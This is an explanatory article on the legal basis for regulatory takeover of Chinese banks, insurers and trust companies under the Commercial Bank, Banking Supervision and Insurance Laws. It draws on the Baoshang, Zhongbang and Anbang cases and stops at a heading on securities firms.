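# The legal basis for regulatory takeover (jieguan) of Chinese financial firms, and whether it could reach AI developers

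## What is a regulatory takeover, and who can order one?

In a regulatory takeover (jieguan, 接管), a Chinese financial regulator appoints a group to run a financial firm for a limited time. The firm may be a bank, an insurer, a securities firm or a trust company, which manages money and property for investors. The regulator does not need a court order. During the takeover, the owners keep their shares and the firm keeps its debts. In May 2019, for example, the banking regulator took over Baoshang Bank, a lender in Inner Mongolia, citing severe credit risk.

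Takeover is one of several measures for dealing with failing financial firms, known together as resolution, and much resolution work uses other measures. The central bank, the People's Bank of China (PBoC), reports that the number of high-risk small and medium-sized banks has fallen well below its peak. The summary in Legal Daily's *中国人民银行发布《中国金融稳定报告（2026）》* (2026) attributes this to repairs at banks that stayed open, mergers and restructurings, and exits from the market. It does not mention takeover, though a takeover can come before any of these.

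The takeover power applies to firms with a financial licence. It does not cover AI developers, which here means companies that train and offer large AI models and hold no such licence. Whether the state could do something similar to them depends on other laws.

### What changes and what does not

For banks, the central text is the 2015 version of the *Commercial Bank Law* (中华人民共和国商业银行法, 1995). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC), which passes most Chinese laws, adopted it. Once a takeover begins, the takeover group exercises the bank's powers of management. The bank's claims and debts don't change, so borrowers still owe the bank and the bank still owes its depositors. The bank also remains the same legal person, so contracts it signed before the takeover still bind it. Article 72 lists dissolution, revocation and bankruptcy as the ways a bank can come to an end,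 and does not include takeover.

No article in the takeover chapter transfers or cancels shares, which implies that shareholders keep them. But they lose their say over the business, and shares in a failing bank may be worth very little.

Several other measures look similar from outside, partly because officials may use more than one of them on the same firm.

| Measure | Who decides | What the state gets | For how long |
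|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover (jieguan, 接管) | The financial regulator | Management of the firm, through the takeover group | A fixed term; at most two years for a bank |
| Rectification (zhengdun, 整顿) | The financial regulator | A team inside the firm that monitors its managers, who stay in post | Until the firm has corrected its problems or the regulator moves to a harsher measure |
| Custody (tuoguan, 托管) | The regulator, or a takeover group acting under it | No direct control: another financial firm runs some or all of the business | The term of the custody arrangement |
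| Revocation (chexiao, 撤销) | The financial regulator | Control of the liquidation | Permanent; the firm ceases to exist |
| Bankruptcy | A court; for a bank, only with the regulator's consent | Nothing as such; the assets go towards paying creditors | Permanent if it ends in liquidation; a reorganised firm carries on |
| Requisition (zhengyong, 征用) | A government authority with a statutory power | Use of property, with a duty to return it or compensate the owner | Until the need has passed |
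| Expropriation (zhengshou, 征收) | A government authority with a statutory power | Ownership, in return for compensation | Permanent |
| Nationalisation | The government, by statute, expropriation or purchase | Ownership of a whole firm or industry | Until the state sells |

A firm can be under takeover and custody at the same time. At Baoshang Bank, the takeover group held management powers, while China Construction Bank, a large state-owned lender, ran the business as custodian.

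A takeover is meant to protect depositors and get the bank working normally again, whereas revocation shuts the firm. The procedure for revocation is in the *Regulations on Closure of Financial Institutions*, which took effect in December 2001. On the day a revocation decision takes effect, the firm stops trading and its debts stop accruing interest. Its senior executives, board and shareholders' meeting lose their functions. A liquidation group then pays individual savers first, and companies and other organisations next. Shareholders divide whatever remains, and their rights end only when the group cancels the firm's registration.

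The state acquires no shares in a firm by taking it over, so a takeover is not a temporary nationalisation. The state becomes the owner only through a further transaction, such as a state-backed investor buying new shares.

### Why banks do not simply go to court

When an ordinary company cannot pay its debts, its creditors can go to court and wait. Suppliers and lenders may lose money, but most of them cannot all withdraw their money on the same day, as a bank's depositors can. The Commercial Bank Law lets individual savers withdraw their deposits freely and bars banks from delaying or refusing payment.

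No bank could meet that duty to everyone at once. The same law requires liquid assets of at least 25% of liquid liabilities, so a bank with 100 billion yuan of debts due soon can comply with 25 billion yuan of cash and assets it can quickly turn into cash. If customers ask for 30 billion in a week, it has to borrow the difference or sell loans in a hurry, probably at a loss. Regulators set stricter requirements for large banks, but a rumour can still bring down a solvent bank. The cushion against losses is also thin, since the statutory minimum for capital is 8% of risk-weighted assets.

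A bank's failure also spreads to other banks, because banks lend to one another and one bank's unpaid debts become another's losses. Depositors at similar banks may also start to doubt their own. The PBoC has given this spread as a reason for legislation. According to the summary in Zhang (2026), *完善中央银行制度！中国人民银行法修订草案首次提请全国人大常委会会议审议*, the PBoC's explanation of an earlier draft revision of the central bank law mentions financial risks that infect one another.

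These two facts are reasons to let an administrative agency decide without warning. A public court hearing on whether a bank is failing could itself cause a run. Even in a bankruptcy case, a court may declare a bank bankrupt only after the regulator agrees.

The argument about runs is strongest for banks. Customers of an insurer or a trust company usually cannot leave as quickly, yet regulators can take over those firms too, so runs cannot be the whole explanation. Licensing is probably part of it, because the state already decides who may own and run the firm, and a takeover extends that control. Taking deposits from the public requires the regulator's approval, as does acquiring 5% or more of a bank's shares. The regulator also vets the bank's directors and senior managers.

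### Who decides

The National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA) decides whether to take over a bank, insurer or trust company, and it appoints the takeover group. Older documents refer to its predecessors. The China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) and the China Insurance Regulatory Commission (CIRC) merged in 2018 into the China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission (CBIRC), which the NFRA replaced in 2023. The Commercial Bank Law gives the takeover power to the banking regulator under the State Council, China's cabinet, but doesn't name the agency, so the power has passed from one agency to the next without any change to the text.

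The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) does the same job for securities, fund and futures firms.

The PBoC lends to firms that run short of cash and watches for damage to the rest of the financial system. It had the power to take over banks until 2003, when bank supervision moved to the new CBRC.

Provincial governments and the authorities below them handle the local consequences. Under the 2001 closure regulations, the local government sets up a leading group headed by one of its officials. The group helps collect debts, keeps public order and pursues people who broke the law.

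The Central Financial Commission, a Communist Party body, ranks above all of these agencies. It sets policy and coordinates them when a failure is large. According to *China's forthcoming financial stability law*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, it sits under the Party's Central Committee and in 2023 replaced a State Council committee on financial stability. It does not sign takeover decisions, and the Commercial Bank Law gives it no role in them. The NFRA or the CSRC has the legal power to order a takeover, but in a big case the decision is very likely made higher up, though outsiders seldom learn how it was reached.

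### The ranks of legal texts, and how a bill becomes law

Chinese legal texts are ranked, and a lower text may not contradict a higher one. The constitution ranks highest, followed by laws passed by the National People's Congress or the NPCSC, administrative regulations issued by the State Council, and departmental rules issued by ministries and regulators such as the NFRA. The Legislation Law, which governs lawmaking, requires a law, rather than a regulation or rule, for some subjects, including the basic system of finance and the expropriation or requisition of non-state property.

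The NPCSC oversees part of this hierarchy. In 2025 it received 2,309 documents for filing and review, including 50 State Council regulations, according to its Legislative Affairs Commission's *关于２０２５年备案审查工作情况的报告* (2025). Old texts can still remain in place. Someone who read only the 2001 closure regulations would look to the wrong agency, because the regulations still name the PBoC as the authority that closes a bank. The Commercial Bank Law, which ranks higher, assigns the liquidation of a closed bank to the banking regulator.

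A bill has no place in the hierarchy of Chinese law, and regulators cannot rely on it until the NPCSC has passed it and it has come into force, even if officials often cite it.

Most financial bills start with the State Council. The Council of Chairpersons, the NPCSC's steering body, decides which session will consider each bill, and a minister or another senior official presents it at its first reading. The justice minister, He Rong, presented the draft Financial Law in June 2026 (Li and Zhang, 2026, *人大常委会丨金融法草案提请全国人大常委会会议初次审议*). The Legislative Affairs Commission then usually publishes the text for comment. The draft Financial Law drew 1,127 comments from the public and 14 letters in a month, according to *金融法草案二次审议稿* (Li, 2026).

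The Constitution and Law Committee, a committee of the full congress, revises bills between readings. Its *关于《中华人民共和国检察公益诉讼法（草案）》修改情况的说明* (2026), which explains changes to a bill on public-interest lawsuits, describes the routine. Staff sent the draft to government departments, local authorities and universities and visited several provinces, and the committee reviewed it article by article before the second reading.

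China's legislature usually passes a bill after a third review, as the news site Asia Financial notes, but the number varies. At the session that ended on 6 November 2026, the National People's Congress Standing Committee (NPCSC) passed a package of small changes to fifteen laws after one reading, a law against cross-border corruption introduced in August after two, and a revised Water Law after three. Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (2026) reports that 154 members attended, enough for a quorum, and that President Xi Jinping completed the process by signing the orders that promulgate the new laws.

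In the title of a Chinese bill, an "amendment" (修正) changes selected articles, while a "revision" (修订) reworks the whole law. NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature, uses this distinction in its *NPCSC Session Watch* (June 2026) to judge how extensive a bill's changes are likely to be.

### What is in force in December 2026

None of the laws that the NPCSC passed or amended on 6 November was a banking, insurance or securities law; the fifteen statutes in the amending decision (2026) deal with matters such as workplace safety, forests and animal disease. The main financial statutes in force are these:

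- The Commercial Bank Law (1995, in the 2015 version), the Banking Supervision Law (in force since 2004, amended in 2006) and the PBoC Law (1995, amended in 2003).
- The Insurance Law and the Securities Law.
- The Enterprise Bankruptcy Law, in force since 2007, which covers companies in general.
- Two sets of State Council regulations: the closure regulations of 2001 and the 2008 regulations on failing securities firms.

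The following are still bills:

- The Financial Stability Law had its first reading in December 2022 and its second in June 2024. In April 2026 a spokesperson for the legislature said that work on it would continue, which, according to Caixin Global's *China to Advance Dual Financial Laws This Year* (2026), ended speculation that the legislature might shelve it.
- The revision of the Banking Supervision Law had its first reading in December 2025 and its second in August 2026. NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (August 2026) expected it to pass by early 2027.
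- The Financial Law had its first reading in June 2026 and its second in November. The second draft has been open for public comment since 6 November, as Caixin reported in *金融法二审稿亮相* (2026).
- Two related revisions are also pending. The PBoC Law had its first reading in June 2026, as Wu (2026) reported in *人大常委会丨中国人民银行法拟修改 健全宏观审慎制度框架*. The Enterprise Bankruptcy Law reached its second reading in August, according to Xinhua's *China mulls 2nd draft revision on enterprise bankruptcy law* (2026).

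## When may the regulator take over a bank, and what does it gain?

The NFRA may take over a bank when an actual or possible credit crisis seriously affects the bank's depositors. It then controls the bank's management for up to two years. The rules consist of only five articles of the Commercial Bank Law and one of the Banking Supervision Law, and they leave much to the regulator's judgement.

### The five articles

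Under Article 64 of the Commercial Bank Law, the regulator may take over a bank that has a credit crisis (信用危机), or is at risk of one, if this seriously affects the interests of depositors. The law does not define a credit crisis, but the term presumably covers a bank that can no longer pay what it owes, or one that people no longer trust to pay. Since a possible crisis is enough, the regulator can act before the bank misses a payment. It can also decide not to act, because the article uses the word "may".

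The same article allows "necessary measures" to protect depositors and restore normal business but does not specify them. The rule that the bank's claims and debts stay as they were also comes from this article.

Under Article 65, the regulator both decides on a takeover and carries it out. Its decision must state the bank's name, the reasons, the takeover organisation and the term. The regulator must announce the decision, but the article sets no deadline.

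Under Article 66, management passes to the takeover group on the day the regulator implements the decision, so the old managers get no notice period in which to move money or sign new contracts.

Article 67 allows the regulator to extend the term when it runs out, but the whole takeover may not last longer than two years. The article sets no standard length for the first term, no test for an extension and no limit on the number of extensions, so a regulator could probably start with six months and renew more than once.

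Article 68 lists the events that end a takeover:

- The original or extended term runs out.
- The bank recovers its ability to do business normally before the term is over.
- The bank merges with another, or a court declares it bankrupt, before the term is over.

Expiry ends the takeover even if the bank is still insolvent. The regulator cannot keep control simply because the work is unfinished.

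### What the Banking Supervision Law adds

Takeover notices also cite the NPCSC's *Banking Supervision Law of the People's Republic of China* (2006). Article 38 of that law, in the version in force since January 2007, has nearly the same trigger, but it protects "other customers" as well as depositors. The addition matters for customers such as Baoshang's, about 200,000 of whom used its personal wealth management services and held investments that are not necessarily deposits. Still, the two triggers will seldom lead to different results, since a bank that cannot pay its investors will soon worry its depositors too.

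Article 38 also lets the regulator "facilitate" a restructuring instead of taking the bank over, according to Beijing Review's English translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Banking Regulation and Supervision* (2007). The Chinese verb (促成) means to help bring something about, so it is hard to read as a power to force a merger on unwilling shareholders or to make an investor put in money.

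Article 38 also covers institutions other than commercial banks, such as rural credit cooperatives and policy banks. It sets no procedure of its own but refers to "relevant laws" and State Council rules. For a commercial bank, that means Articles 64 to 68, so the regulator cannot avoid the two-year limit by relying on Article 38 instead.

### Why no number sets the trigger

Article 39 of the Commercial Bank Law sets a minimum capital ratio of 8%, which lawmakers could have used as a trigger for takeover. Instead, under Article 75, the regulator orders a bank that falls below the minimum to correct the shortfall and fines it between 200,000 and 500,000 yuan. If the case is especially serious, or the bank does not comply in time, the regulator can suspend its business or withdraw its licence.

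Article 37 of the Banking Supervision Law lets the regulator take further measures against a bank that breaks prudential rules, including those on capital. The regulator can halt part of the bank's business, block dividends and restrict asset sales. It can also order the controlling shareholder to transfer its shares, which is a stronger power over owners than any in the takeover articles. Neither Article 37 nor Article 75 mentions takeover, and Article 38 does not require the regulator to try milder measures before a takeover.

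A fixed capital ratio would have been a poor trigger for takeover in the best-known cases, because the ratio is calculated from the bank's own accounts. Baoshang reported a ratio of 10.82% for mid-2015. Zhou Xuedong, the central bank official who later led its takeover group, found it inconceivable that the bank could have arrived at its published figures (his account is translated in Pekingnology's *How Tomorrow Group's Baoshang Bank Failed*). Zhongbang Bank, an online lender in Wuhan that the NFRA took over in July 2026, had long reported about 10.67%, according to *众邦之殇* (2026), a commentary on the news site iFeng. Both ratios are well above the statutory 8%. A public threshold could also set off a run on any bank that came close to it.

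One drawback of the open wording, however, is that it permits delay. By Zhou's account, a task force that began work in May 2017 found that Baoshang's majority shareholder had taken 150 billion yuan out of the bank since 2005. The takeover came two years later. A "possible" credit crisis had surely existed for some time by then, but the regulator had the power to act, not a duty to do so.

The other drawback is that the bank and its owners cannot tell in advance when the regulator will step in. Articles 64 to 68 do not entitle them to a hearing before the decision or promptly after it. They also learn little from the published reasons. The official notices in 2019 and 2026 gave the ground as "serious credit risk" and included no figures.

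That phrase differs slightly from the law, which requires a credit *crisis*. Central Banking's *PBoC takes over city commercial bank in bid to stop contagion* quotes the central bank using the statutory term in 2019, when it explained that Baoshang was an isolated case. A bank contesting a takeover could point to the difference, but the argument looks weak because Article 64 covers a crisis that has not happened yet, and a serious enough credit risk can fairly be described that way.

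### What the takeover group can do

Article 66 gives the group "management powers" without listing them. It can clearly do what a bank's managers do every day, such as making and collecting loans, paying depositors, dismissing staff and suing debtors. It is less clear whether it can make decisions that shareholders ordinarily make. Article 17 of the Commercial Bank Law applies the Company Law to a bank's internal bodies, and under that law the shareholders' meeting votes on mergers and changes of capital.

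A comparison with the 2001 closure regulations supports the narrow reading. Those regulations expressly stop the shareholders' meeting from functioning once the regulator closes a firm, whereas the takeover articles contain no such rule. The NFRA nevertheless takes the broad view. Under its July 2026 notice on Zhongbang, which Xinhua carried in full, the shareholders' meeting, board of directors and board of supervisors all stop work, and the takeover group assumes all their functions. No sentence in Articles 64 to 68 provides for this. The NFRA would presumably argue that a takeover group could hardly rescue a bank if the old owners could outvote it.

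The articles also contain no express power to write down shares or debts, or to move deposits and loans to another bank. The lack of a transfer power is a practical problem because general contract law normally requires a creditor's consent before somebody else takes over a debt, and the takeover articles make no exception. The only statutory words that could help are "necessary measures" in Article 64, which may be too vague to override a creditor's rights. The pending bills would add a list of takeover measures.

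The regulator's powers over people are more definite. Article 40 of the Banking Supervision Law, in Beijing Review's translation, lets it require directors, managers and other staff to carry out their duties as it directs. This is useful in a takeover because the people who know where the loans went are often those who made them. If directors, managers or staff bear direct responsibility, the regulator can also ask the border authorities to stop them leaving China if their departure would harm national interests, and ask the judicial authorities to bar them from transferring property. Both steps need approval from the regulator's head. These powers belong to the regulator, not the takeover group.

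No article requires the group to draw up a plan, publish accounts or report to creditors while it runs the bank. The group's main legal constraints are the aims in Article 64 and the two-year limit.

### Baoshang Bank

Baoshang shows how much regulators could do with these few provisions, and where they needed something else. In the table, months run from the first day of the takeover. The 2019 notice cited the two banking laws without article numbers, so the provisions in the last column are the closest matches in the laws' text, not an official list.

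| Date | Month | Step | Closest legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2019 | 1 | The CBIRC takes over Baoshang for one year | Commercial Bank Law, Articles 64 to 67; Banking Supervision Law, Article 38 |
| 24 May 2019 | 1 | China Construction Bank becomes custodian | No express provision; the takeover group's management powers under Article 66 |
| September 2019 | 4–5 | The group begins a restructuring, which fails | Banking Supervision Law, Article 38 |
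| 30 April 2020 | 12 | The group announces the transfer of the business to two other banks | No express provision; Article 66 and the "necessary measures" in Article 64 |
| May 2020 | 12 | The regulator extends the takeover by six months | Article 67 |
| 13 November 2020 | 18 | Baoshang announces the write-down of its capital bonds | A clause in the bond prospectus |
| 23 November 2020 | 18 | The extended term ends and a court accepts the bankruptcy case | Article 68 for the end of the takeover; Article 71 and the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law for the court case |

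The PBoC and the CBIRC jointly published the 2019 notice of the Baoshang Bank takeover, but the CBIRC made the decision, as Article 65 requires. A machine-translated copy of the notice, Futu's *Baoshang Bank was taken over for a year*, cites both laws as the basis for the decision. China Daily's *China's Baoshang Bank taken over for 1 year* (2019) reports that the stated aim was to protect depositors and other customers. This wording follows Article 38 rather than the narrower Article 64.

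The takeover's first term ran to 23 May 2020. The takeover group's head came from the central bank and its deputy head from the CBIRC, as Kumiko Okazaki of the Canon Institute for Global Studies noted in slides on the takeover (2019). This was lawful because Article 65 requires the decision to name a takeover organisation but does not prescribe who may sit on it.

The takeover articles do not provide for China Construction Bank's role as custodian of Baoshang. But managers may hire another firm to do work for them, so the arrangement fits within Article 66 as long as the takeover group kept the final say. The group needed a custodian because Baoshang was too large for a small team of officials to run by itself. According to Okazaki, the bank had 431.6 billion yuan of assets, 291 outlets and about 8,000 staff at the end of 2016.

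Individual depositors at Baoshang Bank lost nothing, and neither did companies and other banks with claims below 50 million yuan. The central bank guaranteed an average of 90% of larger creditors' claims, according to Caixin's *Insolvent Baoshang Bank Won't Pay Up on $1 Billion Bond* (2020).

Nothing in Articles 64 to 68 allows a regulator to rank creditors by the size of their claims. The ranking came from the guarantee, which promised outside money, much of it from the deposit insurance fund. Legally, the part without a guarantee remained a debt of Baoshang. For example, a company with 500 million yuan in the bank and a 90% guarantee could count on 450 million. It still had a claim for the other 50 million, but against a bank with a huge shortfall. Caixin's sources put the total losses of large creditors at more than 30 billion yuan.

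Zhou's account suggests that the takeover left these creditors better off. Outside professionals examined the bank's books from June 2019, and Zhou reports that, without public funds, ordinary creditors would have received only 500,000 yuan each. Zhou ran the takeover and had reason to defend it, and the account does not show how the examiners arrived at that amount. But the bank was so deeply insolvent that large creditors would almost certainly have lost far more in a bankruptcy without public funds.

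The group first looked for new investors, but the restructuring it launched in September 2019 failed because the losses were too big. It then turned to a new bank, Mengshang Bank, which opened on 30 April 2020 to take over Baoshang's business in Inner Mongolia. Huishang Bank, an existing lender, took over Baoshang's four branches outside the region.

This step has the least support in the takeover articles. Zhou says the group drew on international practice and "existing domestic rules", but does not name the rules. Article 11 of the Commercial Bank Law, which lets the regulator approve new banks, covers the licence for Mengshang. The legal basis for the transfer is harder to identify. Creditors with a full guarantee had little reason to object to a healthier debtor, so consent probably mattered little to them. It mattered more to the other creditors, because the business moved away and,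 as Bloomberg's *Troubled Chinese Lender Writes Off $980 Million of Capital Bonds* (2020) reports, their unprotected claims stayed with Baoshang. This formally complied with the rule in Article 64 that a takeover does not change debts, but in economic terms those creditors now had a claim only on what was left in Baoshang.

In December 2015, Baoshang sold 6.5 billion yuan of ten-year bonds that counted towards its capital. Under the prospectus, the bank could cancel the principal and any interest due, without asking the bondholders, if a "trigger event" occurred. The trigger event was a joint notice by the PBoC and the CBIRC on 11 November 2020 that Baoshang was "seriously insolvent and unable to survive". Two days later, the bank announced in a filing that it would write down the full principal and leave 585.6 million yuan of interest unpaid. *China's Tinier Banks Face Bond Hurdle After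 Baoshang Writes Off USD992 Million* (Yang, 2020) also covered the filing.

The regulators made an official finding, but the bondholders lost their money because they had bought bonds with that clause. A company with a large deposit had agreed to no such clause, so its unprotected claim survived until the bankruptcy, where it could still, at least in theory, recover something. Without the clause, the bondholders would also have been in the bankruptcy, and the regulators could not have used the takeover articles (Articles 64 to 68) to keep them out of it.

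The central bank announced in August 2020 that Baoshang would file for bankruptcy. The original shareholders' equity and the unprotected claims would go into the liquidation, according to Caixin's *China Allows Baoshang Bank to Go Bankrupt in Final Cleanup* (2020). The shareholders had therefore kept their shares, on paper, throughout the takeover.

Baoshang's takeover lasted exactly 18 months, six fewer than the maximum. Under Article 68, a declaration of bankruptcy can end a takeover, but the court declared Baoshang bankrupt only on 7 February 2021, after the term had run out. Going by these dates, the takeover ended because its term expired. Even counting up to the declaration, it lasted less than 21 months, which is still within the limit.

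### A faster takeover in 2026

The NFRA moved more quickly with Zhongbang. Baoshang's customers waited 11 months to learn which banks would take them on. At Zhongbang, the notice that began the takeover on 3 July 2026 already named Hankou Bank, a lender owned by the city of Wuhan, as the recipient of the assets, liabilities, business and staff. The takeover group and both banks said in a joint notice that customers could keep using Zhongbang's channels until the two banks had joined their computer systems. The transfer was still under way in mid-July, according to the financial site JRJ. Zhongbang was also an easier case, with assets of around 130 billion yuan compared with more than 550 billion at Baoshang.

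Local officials also had a bigger role. The Hubei provincial government issued the notice jointly with the NFRA, although the regulator again made the decision alone. The province's financial bureau and the Wuhan city government lead the takeover group, which also includes the local offices of the NFRA and the PBoC. Article 5 of the Banking Supervision Law bars local governments from interfering in supervision, but Article 13 requires them to help deal with failing banks. Local officials can lead a takeover group without breaching either article so long as the group answers to the NFRA.

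In a separate notice on deposits and interbank debts, the takeover group again drew a line at 50 million yuan. It promised individuals full payment, and companies and other banks full cover up to that amount. A company with 80 million yuan in Zhongbang is therefore sure of 50 million. How much of the other 30 million it gets depends on a protection plan, and any remainder becomes a claim in later proceedings. Splitting the money between accounts does not increase the cover, because the group adds together all of a creditor's claims. The notice cites the Deposit Insurance Regulations as its basis rather than the takeover articles (Articles 64 to 68), which supports the view that those articles do not themselves authorise sorting creditors in this way.

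The quick transfer of everything to Hankou Bank will leave no working bank to restore, but protecting depositors is probably a sufficient purpose for a takeover. Article 64 refers to restoring the bank, and on a strict reading the NFRA should use a takeover only when it hopes to return the bank to normal business. However, Article 68 provides for some takeovers to end in a merger or bankruptcy, so lawmakers knew that not every bank would recover.

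The first term of the Zhongbang takeover runs to 2 July 2027. Article 67 allows the NFRA to extend the takeover to 2 July 2028 at the latest.

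## How do the rules differ for insurers, trust companies and securities firms?

The NFRA can take over an insurer that still pays every claim if the insurer has broken the law in a way that may later endanger its solvency. The banking laws don't allow a takeover on this ground. Of the four industries, securities firms have the most detailed takeover rules, and trust companies have almost none of their own.

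### Two grounds for taking over an insurer

The Insurance Law, in its 2015 version, deals with takeover in Articles 144 to 148. Article 144 contains two grounds:

- The solvency ground applies when an insurer's solvency is seriously inadequate (偿付能力严重不足).
- The conduct ground applies when an insurer has breached the Insurance Law, the breach harms the public interest, and it has seriously endangered the insurer's solvency or may do so.

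An insurer can have inadequate solvency even if its assets exceed its debts. The CBIRC's *保险公司偿付能力管理规定* (2021), its rules on insurers' solvency, define solvency as the ability to meet obligations to policyholders. They measure it with two ratios of capital to a required minimum and an overall risk rating. An insurer that must hold 10 billion yuan of capital but has 3 billion has a ratio of only 30%, yet it may still own more than it owes and pay all its claims on time. The Insurance Law doesn't set the ratio at which a shortfall becomes serious, so the regulator has to judge, much as it does with a bank's credit crisis.

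The regulator can use the conduct ground before an insurer has any shortfall. Suppose a controlling shareholder has borrowed the insurer's premium income through a chain of shell companies, in breach of the rules on related-party dealings. The loans still count as good assets, the capital ratio looks healthy, and new premiums cover the claims. The loss will appear only when the loans fall due, perhaps years later. The regulator could act now on the conduct ground by showing the breach, the harm to the public and a reasonable forecast of the loss, whereas on the solvency ground it would have to wait or prove that the accounts were wrong.

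This makes practical sense because a life insurer collects money now and pays much of it out decades later, so it can be unsound for a long time before it runs short of cash. Zhu Junsheng, a former head of research at Tsinghua University's insurance and pension centre, says many insurers' crises began with governance problems rather than weak solvency (interviewed by 涂 (2026), in *施行30年的保险法迎系统性“大修”，修订草案公开征求意见，有哪些变化*).

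The conduct ground covers only breaches of the Insurance Law itself that threaten the insurer's solvency. An insurer that deceives its customers faces a fine under Article 161 and, in serious cases, the loss of its licence, but the deception does not justify a takeover unless it also threatens solvency.

### The takeover group and the ways out

Under Article 145, the regulator decides who sits on the takeover group and how to carry out the takeover, and it announces both. No article states what the group may do. The Commercial Bank Law gives a bank's takeover group "management powers", whereas an insurer's group gets its powers from the regulator's decision. The word "takeover" must mean control of the management, since it would otherwise mean nothing. It is uncertain, as it is for banks, whether Article 145 also lets the regulator suspend the shareholders' meeting. In a doctoral thesis,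 *Reforming China’s Crisis Management and Market Exit Mechanism for Insurers*, Xu (2020) judged that China's system for dealing with failing insurers was not yet well formed.

The same law has fuller rules for rectification. Articles 139 to 143 apply when an insurer fails to set aside proper reserves, fails to reinsure as required or seriously breaks the investment rules. The regulator first orders the insurer to correct the problem. If the insurer misses the deadline, the regulator can appoint a team of insurance professionals and selected company staff to monitor daily business. Existing business continues, but the regulator can stop new sales. The regulator does not have to try rectification before a takeover.

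A takeover leaves the insurer's debts unchanged, so its policies remain valid. Under Article 146 it may last no more than two years, including extensions. There are three ways out:

- If the insurer can do business normally when the term runs out, the regulator ends the takeover and announces this (Article 147).
- If the insurer meets the test in the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law, the regulator may ask a court to reorganise or liquidate it (Article 148). The test is that a company cannot pay debts as they fall due and either its assets do not cover its debts or it clearly lacks the means to pay.
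- If solvency is below the required standard and leaving the insurer open would seriously harm the market and the public interest, the regulator revokes it (Article 149).

These exits don't cover an insurer that is still too weak to run normally after two years but doesn't meet the test for bankruptcy or revocation. A bank's takeover, by contrast, ends when the term expires.

Life insurance has one rule that banking law lacks. When a life insurer goes bankrupt or the regulator revokes it, Article 92 requires it to transfer its life policies and the reserves behind them to another life insurer. If no insurer agrees to take them, the regulator names one that must. This power applies only after revocation or bankruptcy, so a takeover group cannot use it to move policies during the takeover.

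### Anbang

The takeover of Anbang Insurance Group, a large private insurer, rested on the conduct ground. The CIRC took control on 23 February 2018 for one year, announcing that Anbang had broken the law in running its business and that this might seriously endanger its solvency. Prosecutors had charged Anbang's chairman, Wu Xiaohui, with economic crimes. The CIRC did not accuse Anbang of missing payments to policyholders. Its wording closely followed the part of the conduct ground that covers future danger to solvency, so it did not have to show that Anbang was already short of capital.

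In February 2019 its successor, the CBIRC, extended the takeover by a year. It ended the takeover on 22 February 2020, the last day that Article 146 allowed.

The CBIRC's reason for ending the takeover fits the law less neatly. Under Article 147, the test is whether the insurer under takeover has recovered. The CBIRC found instead that Dajia Insurance Group, a new company carved out of Anbang and owned mostly by the insurance protection fund, was broadly able to do business normally. It treated Dajia's health as Anbang's recovery. This reading of Article 147 is generous but practical, since most of the policyholders' interests now depended on Dajia.

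### The proposed revision of the Insurance Law

The Insurance Law is being revised, but the revision is at an earlier stage than the pending banking bills because it is still a regulator's proposal and not yet a bill before the NPCSC. Ding Xiangqun, the head of the NFRA, promised in June 2026 to speed it up, according to Jiemian's *China to accelerate updates to banking and insurance laws* (2026). The NFRA published a consultation draft on 4 September and took comments until 3 October. It said it would then revise the text and work with the legislative authorities on the next steps, as CCPIT's *China seeks stronger regulation with overhaul of Insurance Law* (2026) reports. The draft would expand the law from 185 articles to 214, the biggest change since 2009, according to Caixin's *China Proposes Sweeping Insurance Law Overhaul to Tighten Shareholder Oversight* (2026).

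The September draft keeps the basic takeover framework, as 涂 reports, but adds measures for the stages before and after a takeover. Article 166 would let the regulator set a deadline for improvement and send in a working group as soon as an insurer shows "hidden risks" (风险隐患). According to 北京商报's *加强股东穿透监管 保险法拟修订* (2026), the group would control money transfers, asset sales, staffing, the use of company seals, and the signing and performance of contracts. Managers would keep their posts but act under the group's supervision.

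In practice that could come close to a takeover, because someone who controls an insurer's payments, contracts and seals controls most of what its managers do. The threshold is also much lower than for either ground in Article 144. Zhu told 涂 that regulators would need to balance intervention against a company's self-government.

According to the NFRA's summary, carried by the financial news outlet Yicai, the draft would also define the takeover group's duties, which would help fill the gap in Article 145. During a takeover, it would allow shares and debts to be written down, and debts to be converted into shares, as reported by 杨 (2026) in *股东实控人纳入监管、多项罚金变10倍，时隔十余年保险法再迎大修*. The current Insurance Law does not provide for this. The draft would permit these steps only "in accordance with regulations", and one of the experts in that article, Long Ge, connects the draft's resolution rules to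 the Financial Stability Law. That law is still a bill, so the write-down power may depend on both texts passing.

In 2024, media reported that an earlier version of the draft would have allowed "reasonable changes" to insurance contracts, with the State Council's approval, if an insurer under takeover could not cover its debts. 杨 found no such clause in the September draft. An insurance company lawyer quoted in the article takes this to mean that policies will stay fully binding even if the insurer fails. That may be too confident, because a claim under a policy is also a debt of the insurer, so the protection depends on whether the final rules on debt write-downs exclude policyholders.

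### Trust companies

Trust companies have no takeover statute of their own. Regulators can take them over under Article 38 of the Banking Supervision Law, because Article 2 extends the law's rules on supervising banks to "trust investment companies" (信托投资公司), an older name for the same kind of firm, and Article 38 is in the chapter on supervisory measures. The NFRA's predecessor used this power in July 2020, when regulators took over nine financial firms on one day, including two trust companies. The December 2025 draft revision of the law would keep this arrangement and use the modern name, "trust companies" (信托公司).

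The trigger for taking over a trust company is the same credit crisis as for a bank, but it fits less well. A trust company has no depositors, so the test depends entirely on harm to "other customers". Unlike a bank, it also does not normally owe investors their money back. Under the NFRA's consultation draft of its measures for trust companies (*信托公司管理办法*), property held in trust is separate from the company's own, and managing it creates no debt to the investors. They receive only what the property yields. If an investment fails although the company did its job properly, the loss falls on the trust property.

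Losses on a trust product therefore do not in themselves amount to a credit crisis at the trust company. The case for takeover is stronger when the company has breached its duties and owes compensation, or when investors can no longer trust it to keep their property separate from its own. A takeover group must then look after both the company's own assets and the trust property, and it cannot use one trust's property to pay the company's creditors or another trust's investors.

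Article 38 leaves the rest of the procedure to other laws, but the takeover articles of the Commercial Bank Law cover only commercial banks. The Banking Supervision Law itself sets no maximum term for a trust company's takeover and has no rule that the company's debts stay unchanged. The lack of a rule on debts matters little, since ordinary contract law keeps them in place. The missing time limit is more serious. The NFRA could follow the Commercial Bank Law's two-year limit by analogy, but an owner trying to enforce it would have no clear article to rely on.

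### Securities firms

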